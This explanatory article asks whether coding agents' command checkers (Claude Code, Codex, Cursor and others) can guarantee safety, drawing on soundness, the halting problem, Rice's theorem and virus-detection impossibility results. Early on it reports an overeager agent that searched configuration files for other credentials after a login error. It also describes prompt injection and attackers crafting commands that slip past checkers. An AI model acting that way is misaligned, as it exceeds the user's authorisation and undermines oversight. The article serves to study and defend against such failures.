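# Can an AI agent's conservative check of shell commands guarantee safety?

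## How coding agents decide which shell commands to run

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write, change and test software with little step-by-step direction from a person. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agents in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code. These agents run commands on the user's computer to list files, start test suites, install libraries and send finished code to a server. A wrong command can delete a project or publish a password, so many agents check each command automatically and interrupt the user only when the check does not clear it. Whether a cautious check can guarantee safety or only lowers the odds of harm depends on how the check works and what counts as a command.

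### Shells, commands and agents

A shell is a program that carries out lines of text, called shell commands, by starting other programs and connecting them to files and to each other. Bash is a common shell on Linux. The command `ls`, for example, starts a program that lists the files in a directory, and it does the same thing in every project.

The command `make test` looks just as plain, but it starts a program, make, that runs whatever shell commands are listed under "test" in a project file called the Makefile. In most projects those commands run the automated tests, but they could also empty a database, and the command on the screen would still be `make test`.

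A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a program that sends it a request, reads the reply, carries out the requested actions, sends back the results and repeats until the work is done (Joshi, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, 2026). Engineers call this program a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven, has about a hundred lines of code and gives its model only one tool, a shell.

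Unless something else restrains it, an agent that can run shell commands can do whatever its user can do, including reading or deleting private files, using stored logins, and contacting any server. This is because a program started by another program normally runs under the same user account, and the operating system uses the account to decide what the program may do, whether a person typed the command or a model produced it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a coding agent as a process that acts "under the operator's identity", and objects that this reverses an old principle of computer security, that a program should start with no access and receive only what its task needs.

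### Where a harmful command comes from

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may misjudge how far an effect reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. It may be overeager, understanding the goal but going further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The third reason is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page to steer the agent towards the attacker's aims. The last is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates each model it releases for misalignment.

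A checker's good record against honest mistakes and overeagerness is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker or a misaligned model, which may look for wording that the checker will pass. Anthropic tuned its reviewing model to mistakes and overeager behaviour because it had examples of those from internal testing. It adds that blocking the action is the right defence whatever the cause. That is true provided that the checker recognises the action, but a command such as `make test` reads the same whether it comes from a mistake, overeagerness, an attacker or a misaligned model.

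### From the model to the operating system

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The model's reply includes a structured request to run `make test`. Joshi calls this reply "a request, not a decision". The harness passes the command to its command checker, the part of the agent that reads a proposed command before it runs and returns allow, ask or deny.

If the decision is allow, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts make, and the operating system carries out what make and its child programs request, within the limits of the user's account. The output goes back to the model and the loop continues. If the decision is deny, the command doesn't run, and the model receives the refusal and can propose something else. If the decision is ask, the harness shows the command to a person and waits. Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt for a similar command, `npm test`. The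 user sees the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to automatic review; and no.

Coding agents check shell commands before running them because the effects often cannot be undone. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that stopping the agent or restoring the project's files does not reverse network requests, deployments or completed terminal commands.

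### Claude Code's rules

Claude Code has one of the more thoroughly documented schemes. Users and their organisations write allow, ask and deny rules. A rule can spell out a whole command or leave part of it open with an asterisk, so `npm test *` covers `npm test` with any further arguments. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, regardless of how specific the rules are. If an organisation denies everything that begins with `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, a narrower rule that allows one harmless `aws` command has no effect. The program enforces the rules, not the model, so instructions in a prompt change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits.

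One line of shell text often holds several commands, joined by operators such as `&&` or `;`. Claude Code splits the line at these operators and checks each part. The line runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but a single part can trigger a deny or ask rule, even if it sits inside a loop or another command. If a rule allows `make test`, for example, `ls && make test` runs without a prompt, while `make test && git push` still requires one unless a rule also allows the push.

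The same asymmetry appears in smaller details, such as how rules treat a command that begins by setting a variable for the program it starts. An allow rule matches such a command only if the variable is on a list of known-safe ones, while a deny rule matches regardless. Joshi explains that approving a command requires an exact reading of it, but refusing has to catch anything that might be dangerous, "and one reading cannot do both". Joshi would let a command run without asking the user only if the checker reads every character exactly as the shell will, and reports that the harness Joshi built does not yet meet this standard.

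Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that it treats as read-only and runs without needing a rule. The list includes `ls`, `cat` (which prints a file), `grep` (which searches text) and those forms of the version-control program git that only display information. Users cannot edit the list, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command on it. Anthropic does not name `make` among these commands.

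Even a command on the list brings up a prompt in Manual mode, the mode in which a person answers, when something in the line could turn a read into more than a read:

- The search program `find` has options that delete files or run other programs, so Claude Code asks when they appear. It also asks when a wildcard in the line might expand into one.
- Changing to a different directory and then running git prompts, because git can execute programs that the new directory supplies.
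- Setting certain special shell variables prompts, even if the rest of the line is harmless.
- A line that Claude Code cannot fully parse prompts, and so does any line of more than 10,000 characters, which is the most its analysis handles.

Allow rules cannot approve a removal that Claude Code recognises as targeting a critical path. Anthropic uses this term for the filesystem root, the home directory, the working directory and a few other directories.

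In Manual mode, commands that no list or rule covers also prompt the user for approval. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes this behaviour as fail-closed matching. "Fail-closed" is an engineering term for a mechanism that withholds permission when it has no instructions.

Manual mode used to be the normal starting point. In August 2026, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic began to start new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode instead, and from version 2.1.283 auto mode is the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The deny, ask and allow rules still come first in auto mode. Read-only commands and edits inside the project then go ahead, with a few exceptions, and nearly everything else goes to a second language model rather than to a person. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*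 sets out what each mode runs without asking. Applied to the two example commands, four of the modes compare like this:

| Mode | `ls` | `make test`, if no rule covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | runs | Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto | normally runs | a second language model decides |
| dontAsk | runs | Claude Code refuses |
| bypassPermissions | runs | runs |

### What "conservative" means

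A checker is conservative if it asks for approval or refuses whenever it cannot establish that a command is harmless. For example, Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot parse a line, even though the line may well be harmless.

Anthropic also uses "conservative" to describe the reviewing model in auto mode, but there it refers to doubt about consent. The model treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion. A checker can be strict about consent but lax about what a command does, or the reverse. Below, "conservative" refers to doubt about what the command does.

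A checker can err by allowing a harmful command, which is a false negative, or by stopping a harmless one, which is a false positive. Stopping a command can mean refusing it or asking someone to approve it. Allowing every command would eliminate false positives, and refusing every command would eliminate false negatives but make the agent useless. A conservative checker accepts more false positives to reduce false negatives.

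False positives take up users' time, and they can also lead to false negatives, because people who tire of prompts about harmless commands write rules that also suppress prompts about harmful ones. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which execute whatever code they receive, and Anthropic regards those rules as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Anthropic says people write such blanket rules for convenience. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is active, but they stay in force in Manual mode, so how conservative a checker is in practice depends on its settings as much as on its code.

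### Patterns, parsers and language models

The simplest checkers match names and patterns. In Visual Studio Code, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a user can approve a prefix such as `npm run lint` or write a regular expression, a formal description of a character pattern. By default, the editor compares it with each subcommand separately. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, instead matches commands against 47 dangerous patterns, plus twelve more that apply even when the user has switched approvals off. When a command is one that nobody anticipated, a checker with a list of safe commands prompts the user for approval, while a checker with a list of dangerous commands lets it run.

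Other checkers parse the command first. They work out which programs the line would start, with which arguments and in what order, and apply rules to the result. Claude Code does some of this when it splits a line before matching. Codex draws the boundary of what it will parse very tightly, as OpenAI's *Rules* explains. If the line consists only of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, Codex splits it, applies its rules to each command and keeps the strictest answer. If the line contains anything more elaborate, such as a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex leaves it whole and treats it as a single call to the shell. OpenAI calls this conservative behaviour, and it is, as long as no rule allows calls to the shell in general. (The rules govern commands that are to run outside Codex's sandbox, the limits that the operating system enforces on a running command.)

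A checker can parse commands carefully without being conservative. OpenCode, another agent that Barbaste and colleagues examined, parses every Bash command with a full grammar, but its default rule allows almost anything inside the project.

The third approach is to ask a language model, which can use the conversation to judge whether the command fits what the user wanted. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode works this way, as does the one in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent that decides on requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues observe that the two companies have converged on the same sequence of checks: fixed rules, then a language model, then a person or the operating system as a backstop. Their study describes the code but does not measure how well it works.

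Pattern matchers and parsers can't determine what `make test` will do, because they check only the command line and the result depends on the Makefile. A pattern matcher returns the same decision even after someone rewrites the Makefile. A parser can identify one program, one argument and no operators, but not what the Makefile contains. A language model may do better because it may receive more than the command line. In the review requests that Claude Code itself sends, the model receives the agent's earlier edits, including any Makefile entry the agent wrote in the same session. It doesn't receive the contents of files the agent only read, because Anthropic removes them to keep hostile text away from the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer in Codex, by contrast, typically receives relevant tool outputs, including any hostile text, and can run read-only checks to fill gaps, though OpenAI says the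 reviewer rarely does.

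## What a guarantee is and what best effort means

A guarantee here is a claim that holds for every command and every attacker within stated limits, supported by an argument from stated assumptions. A best-effort measure is meant to reduce harm, with no claim that it covers every case. Even a checker that cannot determine what `make test` will do can guarantee that it never runs such a command without asking.

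### The parts of a guarantee

*Introduction*, the opening lecture of MIT's course on computer systems security, defines a secure system as one that achieves some property despite attacks. The lecturer includes the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do, in that definition. So nobody can say whether a command checker is secure until someone has written down what it should prevent (the policy) and which attackers it should withstand (the threat model). A guarantee needs both, along with a list of assumptions and an argument.

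The policy states which effects a command may have on files, programs and the network. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) presents a checker called ShellPlan and proves a guarantee for it. ShellPlan's read-only policy forbids every lasting change to a file and every program outside an approved list. The guarantee does not cover the secrecy of files outside the project, so an approved program that printed the user's private key would not violate it.

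A system can enforce its policy perfectly and still fail its owner if the policy is bad. MIT's example is a business-class ticket that a passenger may change at any time without a fee. Some booking systems allowed changes even after boarding, so a passenger could board, move the ticket to the next flight, and repeat this forever.

Li's threat model gives the attacker control of the text the agent reads and the files inside the project, including its scripts. The attacker cannot change programs installed elsewhere on the computer or settings outside the project. Threat models can go out of date. MIT's login system Kerberos, built in the mid-1980s, used 56-bit keys on the assumption that no attacker could try all of them. Trying all of them now costs about $100, according to the same lecture.

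The assumptions are the facts that the argument takes for granted. Li assumes, among other things, that each approved program, when started with permitted options, writes no files apart from a few listed exceptions. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, list their assumptions on a page called *What the Proofs Assume*. They include the assumptions that the hardware works and that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. The developers don't regard the list as a weakness, because a sceptic can examine these few things instead of many thousands of lines of code. They add that even with a proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory.

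A guarantee needs an argument because security is what an MIT lecture calls a negative goal. The lecture's example is a file of student grades that only teaching assistants may open. One successful attempt shows that an assistant can open the file, but showing that nobody else can requires ruling out every way they might do it, including ways that no tester thought of. Li's argument is a mathematical proof that starts with simple commands and works up to commands with others nested inside them.

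In notation close to Li's, the claim that a guarantee makes about a command checker is:

**For every s in S and every σ in Σ: if C(s) = allow, then Eff(s, σ) ⊆ P.**

Here s is a command, and σ (sigma) is the state of the computer when the command starts, including its files and settings. C(s) is the checker's answer. Eff(s, σ) is the set of effects of running s in state σ, P is the set of effects that the policy permits, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The threat model defines the set of commands S and the set of starting states Σ, which must include every command and starting state that the attacker could bring about. The assumptions describe how programs behave and are needed to work out Eff.

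The formula must hold for every σ, which is a strong requirement. If a checker that reads only the command text allows `make test`, the effects must respect the policy whatever the Makefile contains. When an attacker can write the Makefile, some of those effects won't. The designer can have the checker block `make test`, or can restrict Σ to projects whose Makefile the user trusts. Restricting Σ makes the formula true without making any project safer. Li's theorem does not cover `make`.

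A claim can be worded as a guarantee without an argument to support it. Joshi's standard is that every command, in every mode that asks for approval, must be read exactly as the shell will read it. Joshi calls this an invariant, a statement that must always hold, but it is a design goal as long as Joshi's own harness falls short of it. Even if it held, it would guarantee only a correct reading, and a correctly read command can still delete a file.

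### Soundness and completeness

The formula above defines a sound checker, which never allows a command whose effects break the policy. A complete checker allows every command whose effects respect the policy. Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* describes the same two properties for program analysis, where a sound tool rejects all violations and a complete one accepts everything desirable.

Take a world with only four commands and a policy that no file may change. `ls` lists files and `rm --help` prints instructions, so both respect the policy. `mv notes.txt old.txt` renames a file and `rm notes.txt` deletes one, so both break it. Five toy checkers then compare as follows, where "stops" covers both asking and refusing:

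| Toy checker | `ls` | `rm --help` | `mv notes.txt old.txt` | `rm notes.txt` | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops everything | stops | stops | stops | stops | yes | no |
| Allows everything | allows | allows | allows | allows | no | yes |
| Allows only `ls` | allows | stops | stops | stops | yes | no |
| Stops whatever starts with `rm` | allows | stops | allows | stops | no | no |
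| Has the right answer listed for each | allows | allows | stops | stops | yes | yes |

The checker in the last row is possible because there are only four commands, so someone can list the right answer for each. No checker can be both sound and complete for the full shell language because the problem is undecidable, as explained next.

"Sound" and "complete" swap meanings when the point of view changes, and Meyer thinks this causes much of the confusion about them. If a bank's fraud filter rejects an honest purchase, the filter is incomplete to the bank, which wants to stop fraud, but unsound to a customer who expects the card to work whenever there is credit. For the shell command checks discussed here, a violation is always a harmful command, so an unsound checker is one that lets a harmful command through.

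A guarantee of soundness covers only the commands that the checker allows without user approval. If the checker prompts a tired user, who approves a command that wipes the disk, the guarantee still holds. A checker that prompts very often therefore moves much of the risk to the user.

The first toy checker shows that soundness is easy to achieve when nothing else matters. Meyer thinks that missed violations do more damage than false alarms, and that designers who must give something up should give up completeness. But Meyer also reports a rule known to anyone who has worked on such tools, that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people stop reading its warnings. Claude Code's users react the same way when they write blanket allow rules.

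It is therefore useful to ask which guarantee a checker can offer and how many prompts that guarantee requires. A designer can reduce prompts by choosing a weaker policy, for example one that permits changes inside the project and forbids them elsewhere, or by assuming a weaker attacker. Alternatively, the designer can keep the stronger policy and assume the stronger attacker, but let only a small set of thoroughly analysed commands run without a prompt.

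Builders of program analysers often accept a weaker guarantee, which Meyer describes under the name "soundiness". The tool is sound except where a program uses language features that the tool cannot handle yet. This may be reasonable in a bug finder, because a missed bug leaves the programmer no worse off than before. But an attacker will choose commands that use features a command checker cannot handle, so a conservative checker has to stop those commands.

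### Why a low error rate is not a guarantee

Many checkers do not aim for soundness. *CARE* (2026) describes a checker that examines each shell command on its own and is meant to detect harmful ones "with high precision and recall". Precision is the share of stopped commands that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful commands that the checker stops. A sound checker has 100% recall over every possible command, but an experiment can only measure recall on the commands it tests.

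How much does a perfect test score show? Suppose that a checker fails on a proportion p of harmful commands, and that a tester draws n of them at random and independently. The chance that the checker stops all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the value of p at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke, so the equation is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a checker stops all of 3,000 randomly drawn harmful commands, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 0.1% of such commands. If it missed more than that, it would stop all 3,000 less than one time in twenty.

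A failure rate of 0.1% still leaves a 63% chance of at least one miss in the next thousand harmful commands. The rate also applies only to commands drawn in the same way as the test commands. If the tester sampled one model's honest mistakes, the rate applies to that kind of mistake by that model, and perhaps not to the honest mistakes of the model's successor.

A failure rate estimated from random tests does not apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose commands at random. Suppose one harmful command in a million gets past a checker. A random test of 3,000 harmful commands would reveal the gap about 0.3% of the time. But an attacker who finds that command, by reading the checker's source code or by patient trial, can send it repeatedly, and the checker will fail every time.

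Li's own test resembles the example. ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 attack cases, but 3 divided by 4,174, about 0.07%, is not a valid conclusion here because of how the cases were collected. They came from published security advisories, templates and systematic variations, and 2,685 were mutations produced for a single test suite. Variations on one idea tend to fail or succeed together, and Li did not remove duplicates between suites. The result is good evidence that ShellPlan withstands the kinds of attack Li collected. For other commands, Li relies on the proof and uses further tests to check whether the proof's assumptions hold in practice.

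When the checker is a language model, its safety can only be measured, because nobody has an argument that covers every answer the model might give. *Flowsh* (2026), which proposes a shell that tracks where data comes from, concludes that AI models make mistakes "and thus cannot guarantee security". That follows if the mistakes include allowing harmful commands. A model that erred only by stopping harmless commands would be annoying but sound. A sound checker also stays sound when followed by a model that can only turn an allow into an ask, because the model can make the combined check stricter but never laxer.

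### Why a fixed rule is not a guarantee either

Language models can answer the same question differently at different times, so fixed rules seem more dependable. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, offers both. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends Auto-review, in which a model (the "classifier") judges calls that are not on the user's list of allowed actions and cannot run in a sandbox. For people who want "deterministic behavior", Cursor also has a mode that uses the list without the model.

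A deterministic checker always gives the same answer for the same input, but that answer can be wrong every time. The toy checker that stops every command starting with `rm` is deterministic but neither sound nor complete. *CARE* also builds its evidence by deterministic steps, yet it states its aim in terms of precision and recall.

Determinism lets an engineer reproduce a failure and fix it, lets an auditor predict what a set of rules will do, and makes a proof about the checker far easier to write. Repeatability also helps an attacker, because a command that passes once will keep passing until somebody changes the rule.

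### What vendors claim for their checks

The makers of coding agents mostly acknowledge that their command matching is best effort. As of December 2026, Microsoft's documentation for Visual Studio Code states that "Command matching is best effort" and tells users to turn to sandboxing if they want to restrict access to files or the network. In the mode where a model decides what needs review, users can give the model instructions in plain English, which Microsoft calls "model guidance, not guaranteed checks". Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* gives an "important limit" for each control it recommends, including the sandbox, which covers supported processes but not every tool.

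In early documentation, Cursor wrote that it did not consider its list of allowed commands a security control, and a later version said the list was "not a security guarantee". The current text, *Agent Security*, also covers the model-based mode and describes the whole range as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". A copy kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that this wording was in place by June 26, 2026, four weeks after Auto-review became Cursor's recommended default. Cursor writes that the classifier "can make mistakes", either allowing a call that the user would have blocked or blocking one that the user would have allowed.

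Other vendors attach the warning to a particular feature. Anthropic writes that a deny or ask rule in Claude Code covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also describes rules that try to constrain a command's arguments as fragile. GitHub explains that its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, finds file paths in a shell command by looking for text that resembles a path, and may miss some in complex commands. Both companies point to a sandbox for firmer limits.

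These statements show that the vendor offers no argument covering every command, but they aren't evidence that the checks fail often. A vendor has legal and commercial reasons to promise little, and "best effort" could describe a check that misses one harmful command in ten or one in a million. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, fairly describes what the checks offer without a guarantee when it calls rules that deny commands by their text "guardrails against accidents". The instructor who wrote the slides uses about twenty such rules on a personal laptop, allows every other command, and relies on saved copies of the work and on reviewing changes afterwards.

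Google used to warn that in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, rules excluding particular commands relied on simple string matching and were "not a security mechanism". It advised users to list the commands they wanted to allow instead. Google's current page, *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, no longer includes the warning. It marks the exclusion setting as deprecated and directs users to a newer system of rules. Those rules can still match a command by its opening words or by a pattern, so the warning's removal doesn't show that the check is stronger.

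Google's *Policy engine*, the documentation for the newer system, uses the word "guarantees" for the order in which rules apply. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, which the program divides by 1,000 and adds to a whole number for the rule's source (4 for users, 5 for administrators). A user's rule can therefore never score above 4.999, so an administrator's rule always wins. This does guarantee the order, but the winning rule may still allow a command that deletes the project.

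## Why no checker can be right about every command

The toy checker that was both sound and complete had the right answer listed for each of its four commands. A real shell accepts endlessly many commands, so nobody can list all the answers, and a real checker has to work them out by a general method. No general method can always predict correctly what a program will do, and this proven limit applies to shell commands because a shell command can start any program.

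### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. For example, `ls` halts after printing its list, but a program that repeats one instruction forever does not halt. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes any program and any input and always correctly determines whether the program halts on that input.

Running a program and waiting does not reliably show whether it halts. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* points out that if the tester gives up after a million steps, there is a program that halts at step 1,000,001.

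In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Textbooks usually credit him with proving that no algorithm can tell whether a program will halt, which is nearly the same problem, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that his paper doesn't mention halting. The logician Stephen Kleene gave the now familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book introduced the name "halting problem" to the literature.

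Suppose that an algorithm H solves the halting problem. A programmer can then use H to build another program, Q. Q takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p would halt if it received its own text as input. Q loops forever if p would halt, and halts at once if p would not.

When Q runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's output is "halts", and it halts if H's output is "does not halt". H is wrong in both cases, so an H that is always right cannot exist.

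Computers have also checked this result. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) guided a theorem-proving program through a proof for programs written in Lisp.

### From halting to deleting a file

For any program P and any file f, we can form the command "run P, then delete f". In Bash, `make test; rm notes.txt` has this form. The shell runs the tests and deletes the file only after they finish. If the tests hang, the shell never deletes the file.

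So the command deletes f exactly when P halts. If a checker were always right about deletion, a programmer could find out whether P halts by giving the checker this command. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every P, so no checker can be right about deletion for every command.

This argument has a gap, because P might itself delete f and then run forever. Evans, whose version concerns viruses rather than deletion, closes the gap by redirecting P's file operations to a temporary copy of the files. P still halts in the same cases, but only the last step of the command can delete the real f.

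Suppose the policy is that no command may delete f. A sound and complete checker would have to allow "run P, then delete f" if P runs forever and stop it if P halts. Answering "ask" doesn't help, because asking also counts as stopping the command.

The mistake may not matter much in practice. A checker that blocks `make test; rm notes.txt` is wrong only if the tests hang, and few users would complain about the block in that case.

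Even a very short program can be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A few lines of code can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and delete f on finding an exception. This program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, and Pérez-Acle describes the conjecture as open. Trial runs of up to a million steps found no violation, but they do not settle whether the program is harmless.

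### Confirming harm and confirming harmlessness

A checker with no time limit could simulate "run P, then delete f" on a copy of the files and return "deny" as soon as the simulated deletion happens. This works if P halts, but if P never halts, the simulation never ends and the checker never returns an answer.

The checker still can't decide every case if it searches for a proof of harmlessness while the simulation runs. If every harmless command had a machine-checkable proof, either the simulation would reveal harm or the search would find a proof, and together they would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So whatever reliable proof system the checker uses, some harmless commands have no proof in it. Watching a program will eventually reveal any forbidden action it takes, but Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules relying on finite, machine-checkable evidence can clear every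 safe program without also clearing an unsafe one.

Policies about secrets are even harder to check. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secrets the program received. A leak is obvious if the two outputs differ at some point, but if one output stops early, an observer can't tell whether it has ended or is only slow. No general method can confirm every violation of this rule, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

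### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that the same limit applies beyond deletion, to almost any question about what a program produces.

Rice's theorem concerns sets of whole numbers that a program can list, in any order and perhaps without ever finishing. Mathematicians call these recursively enumerable sets. The theorem can be stated like this:

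**Let A be a collection of recursively enumerable sets that contains at least one such set and leaves out at least one. Then no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the set that the program lists belongs to A.**

To apply this to commands, we can number every possible file and treat the files a program deletes as the set it lists. The property "deletes file 7" then corresponds to the collection of all sets that contain 7. Some programs delete file 7 and others do not, so the theorem applies. The same method works for the files a program changes or the messages it sends.

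The theorem has two conditions. The property must depend only on the program's results, so that two programs with the same results either both have it or both lack it. Some programs must have the property and others must lack it. Questions that fail either condition may be easy to answer:

| Question about a command | Does Rice's theorem apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it ever delete file f? | yes | Some commands do and others do not |
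| Does it leave every file unchanged? | yes | Some commands do and others do not |
| Does it change the same files as a given approved command? | yes | Some commands do and others do not |
| Does its text contain `rm`? | no | Commands with the same effects can have different texts |
| Does it finish within ten seconds? | no | Programs with the same results can differ in speed |
| Does it send data from a computer that has no network connection? | no | The answer is no for every command |

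A checker can therefore be perfectly accurate about a command's text. Errors come in when it uses the text to predict effects.

The problem would remain even if every program were certain to finish. Rice extended the theorem to functions that return a result for every input. A command could read a number n from a file, run P for n steps, and delete f if P has halted by then. This command always finishes, but a guarantee has to hold for every starting state of the computer, and so for every n that the file might contain. The command deletes f for some n if and only if P halts, so a checker that was right about this command for every P would again solve the halting problem.

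Rice's theorem rules out only a general method. Rice wrote that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and a checker's list of read-only commands consists of such special cases.

### Programs that consult the checker

The arguments so far show that every checker makes mistakes, but they don't identify a command that a given checker gets wrong. Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, gave an argument that identifies one. He set it out in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and published it in the journal *Computers & Security* as *Computer Viruses* (1987).

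Cohen defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a detector D correctly classifies every program as a virus or as clean. Someone could write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as clean. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so D has raised a false alarm. If D classifies it as clean, the program spreads, so D has missed a virus.

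A command checker has the same problem. A command could run a copy of the checker on itself, delete f if the result is "allow", and otherwise do nothing. A checker that allows this command is unsound, because the command then deletes f. A checker that stops it is incomplete, because the command would have done nothing. A conservative checker stops the command, and the user loses nothing of value.

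Adding the command to a list of exceptions creates a new checker, which will still be wrong about a command that runs the new checker on itself and does the opposite of its verdict. Every checker that always answers must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add the right answers for those commands and obtain a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

Cohen's result still allows each particular virus to have its own detector, and Cohen wrote that this was always possible. But in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, Chess and White (2000) proved that for some viruses no detector is free of errors. They treated a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others, because many viruses change form as they spread. They described a virus that replaces one of its own parts with a random program each time it copies itself. For any detector,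 some possible copy contains that detector, runs it on its own code and does the opposite of what the detector predicts.

3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains how the two results fit together. In logical notation, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", they are:

- **Cohen:** ∀ detector ∃ virus that the detector does not detect perfectly.
- **Chess and White:** ∃ virus ∀ detector, the detector does not detect it perfectly.

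Chess and White's result rules out only perfect detection of their virus. A detector can still catch every copy if it also flags some programs that look like copies but never spread. Chess and White thought no user would object to those false positives, and expected their result to have little immediate effect on virus detection in practice.

Cohen argued that detecting viruses by their behaviour is also undecidable, because a program may turn harmful only on certain inputs. However, a monitor that can stop a program just before a forbidden action does not have to predict anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that an error-free monitor exists exactly when an algorithm can tell forbidden sequences of actions from permitted ones.

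### Finite memory and time limits

The proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, and Evans acknowledges that this makes the halting problem solvable in principle for them. A real computer has a finite number of possible states. If it returns to an earlier state and receives no outside input, it will repeat the same steps forever. A checker could therefore simulate the command until it halts or repeats a state.

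The number of states makes this useless in practice. One gigabyte of memory holds 8,589,934,592 bits, and each bit doubles the number of possible states, so the total is 2 to the power 8,589,934,592. That number has about 2.6 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A computer a trillion times faster would take only twelve digits off the waiting time.

The argument from finite memory also assumes that the computer receives no input from outside. The effects of a command that downloads a file can depend on what a server sends, and the server's reply is not in the computer's memory when the check runs.

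A limit on the length of commands has a similar weakness. Only finitely many lines fit within Claude Code's 10,000-character limit, so in principle a complete list of right answers exists for them. But even using only the 95 printable ASCII characters, the number of possible lines has 19,778 digits, and compiling the list would require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

A time limit is more practical. Suppose the harness shuts down any command still running after ten minutes, along with everything it started. A checker can then find out whether the command deletes f in that time by running it for up to ten minutes and watching. On the user's real files, this test would detect the deletion too late to prevent it. Running the test on a copy of the computer avoids damaging those files, but it takes as long as the command itself and shows only what happens from that one starting state.

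A cleverer checker might be faster for many commands, but it cannot be faster for all. Pérez-Acle proves that for any time limit, a checker that is always right must spend essentially the whole limit on some programs. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself. If the checker always answered quickly, the program would have time left to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

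### How often hard commands occur

Undecidability means that no checker can be right about every possible command, but it doesn't determine how common the mistakes are. Most commands that coding agents run are simple, and a checker doesn't have to solve the halting problem to establish that `ls` deletes nothing. A checker could be right about every command that a particular user ever runs.

Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs, and on programs designed to contradict the checker, to see how often hard cases arise by chance. Based on the results, Pérez-Acle called the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". This is encouraging for honest mistakes, but programmers and their agents don't write random commands, so the simulations do not give an error rate for a coding agent.

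An attacker can search for hard cases. Pérez-Acle also proves that any sound set of rules that takes n bits to write down fails to clear some harmless program of about n bits. Adding rules can clear more programs, but never all the harmless ones.

With a sound checker, those omissions cause extra prompts or refusals. An attacker who finds them can annoy the user but cannot get a harmful command allowed. An unsound checker can allow harmful commands among the hard cases, and an attacker needs only one of them.

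### Language models are algorithms too

These results also apply to language models, even if they use something like judgement instead of fixed rules, because a language model is an algorithm. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a deterministic algorithm that takes a text and returns a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. A program then picks tokens at random according to those probabilities.

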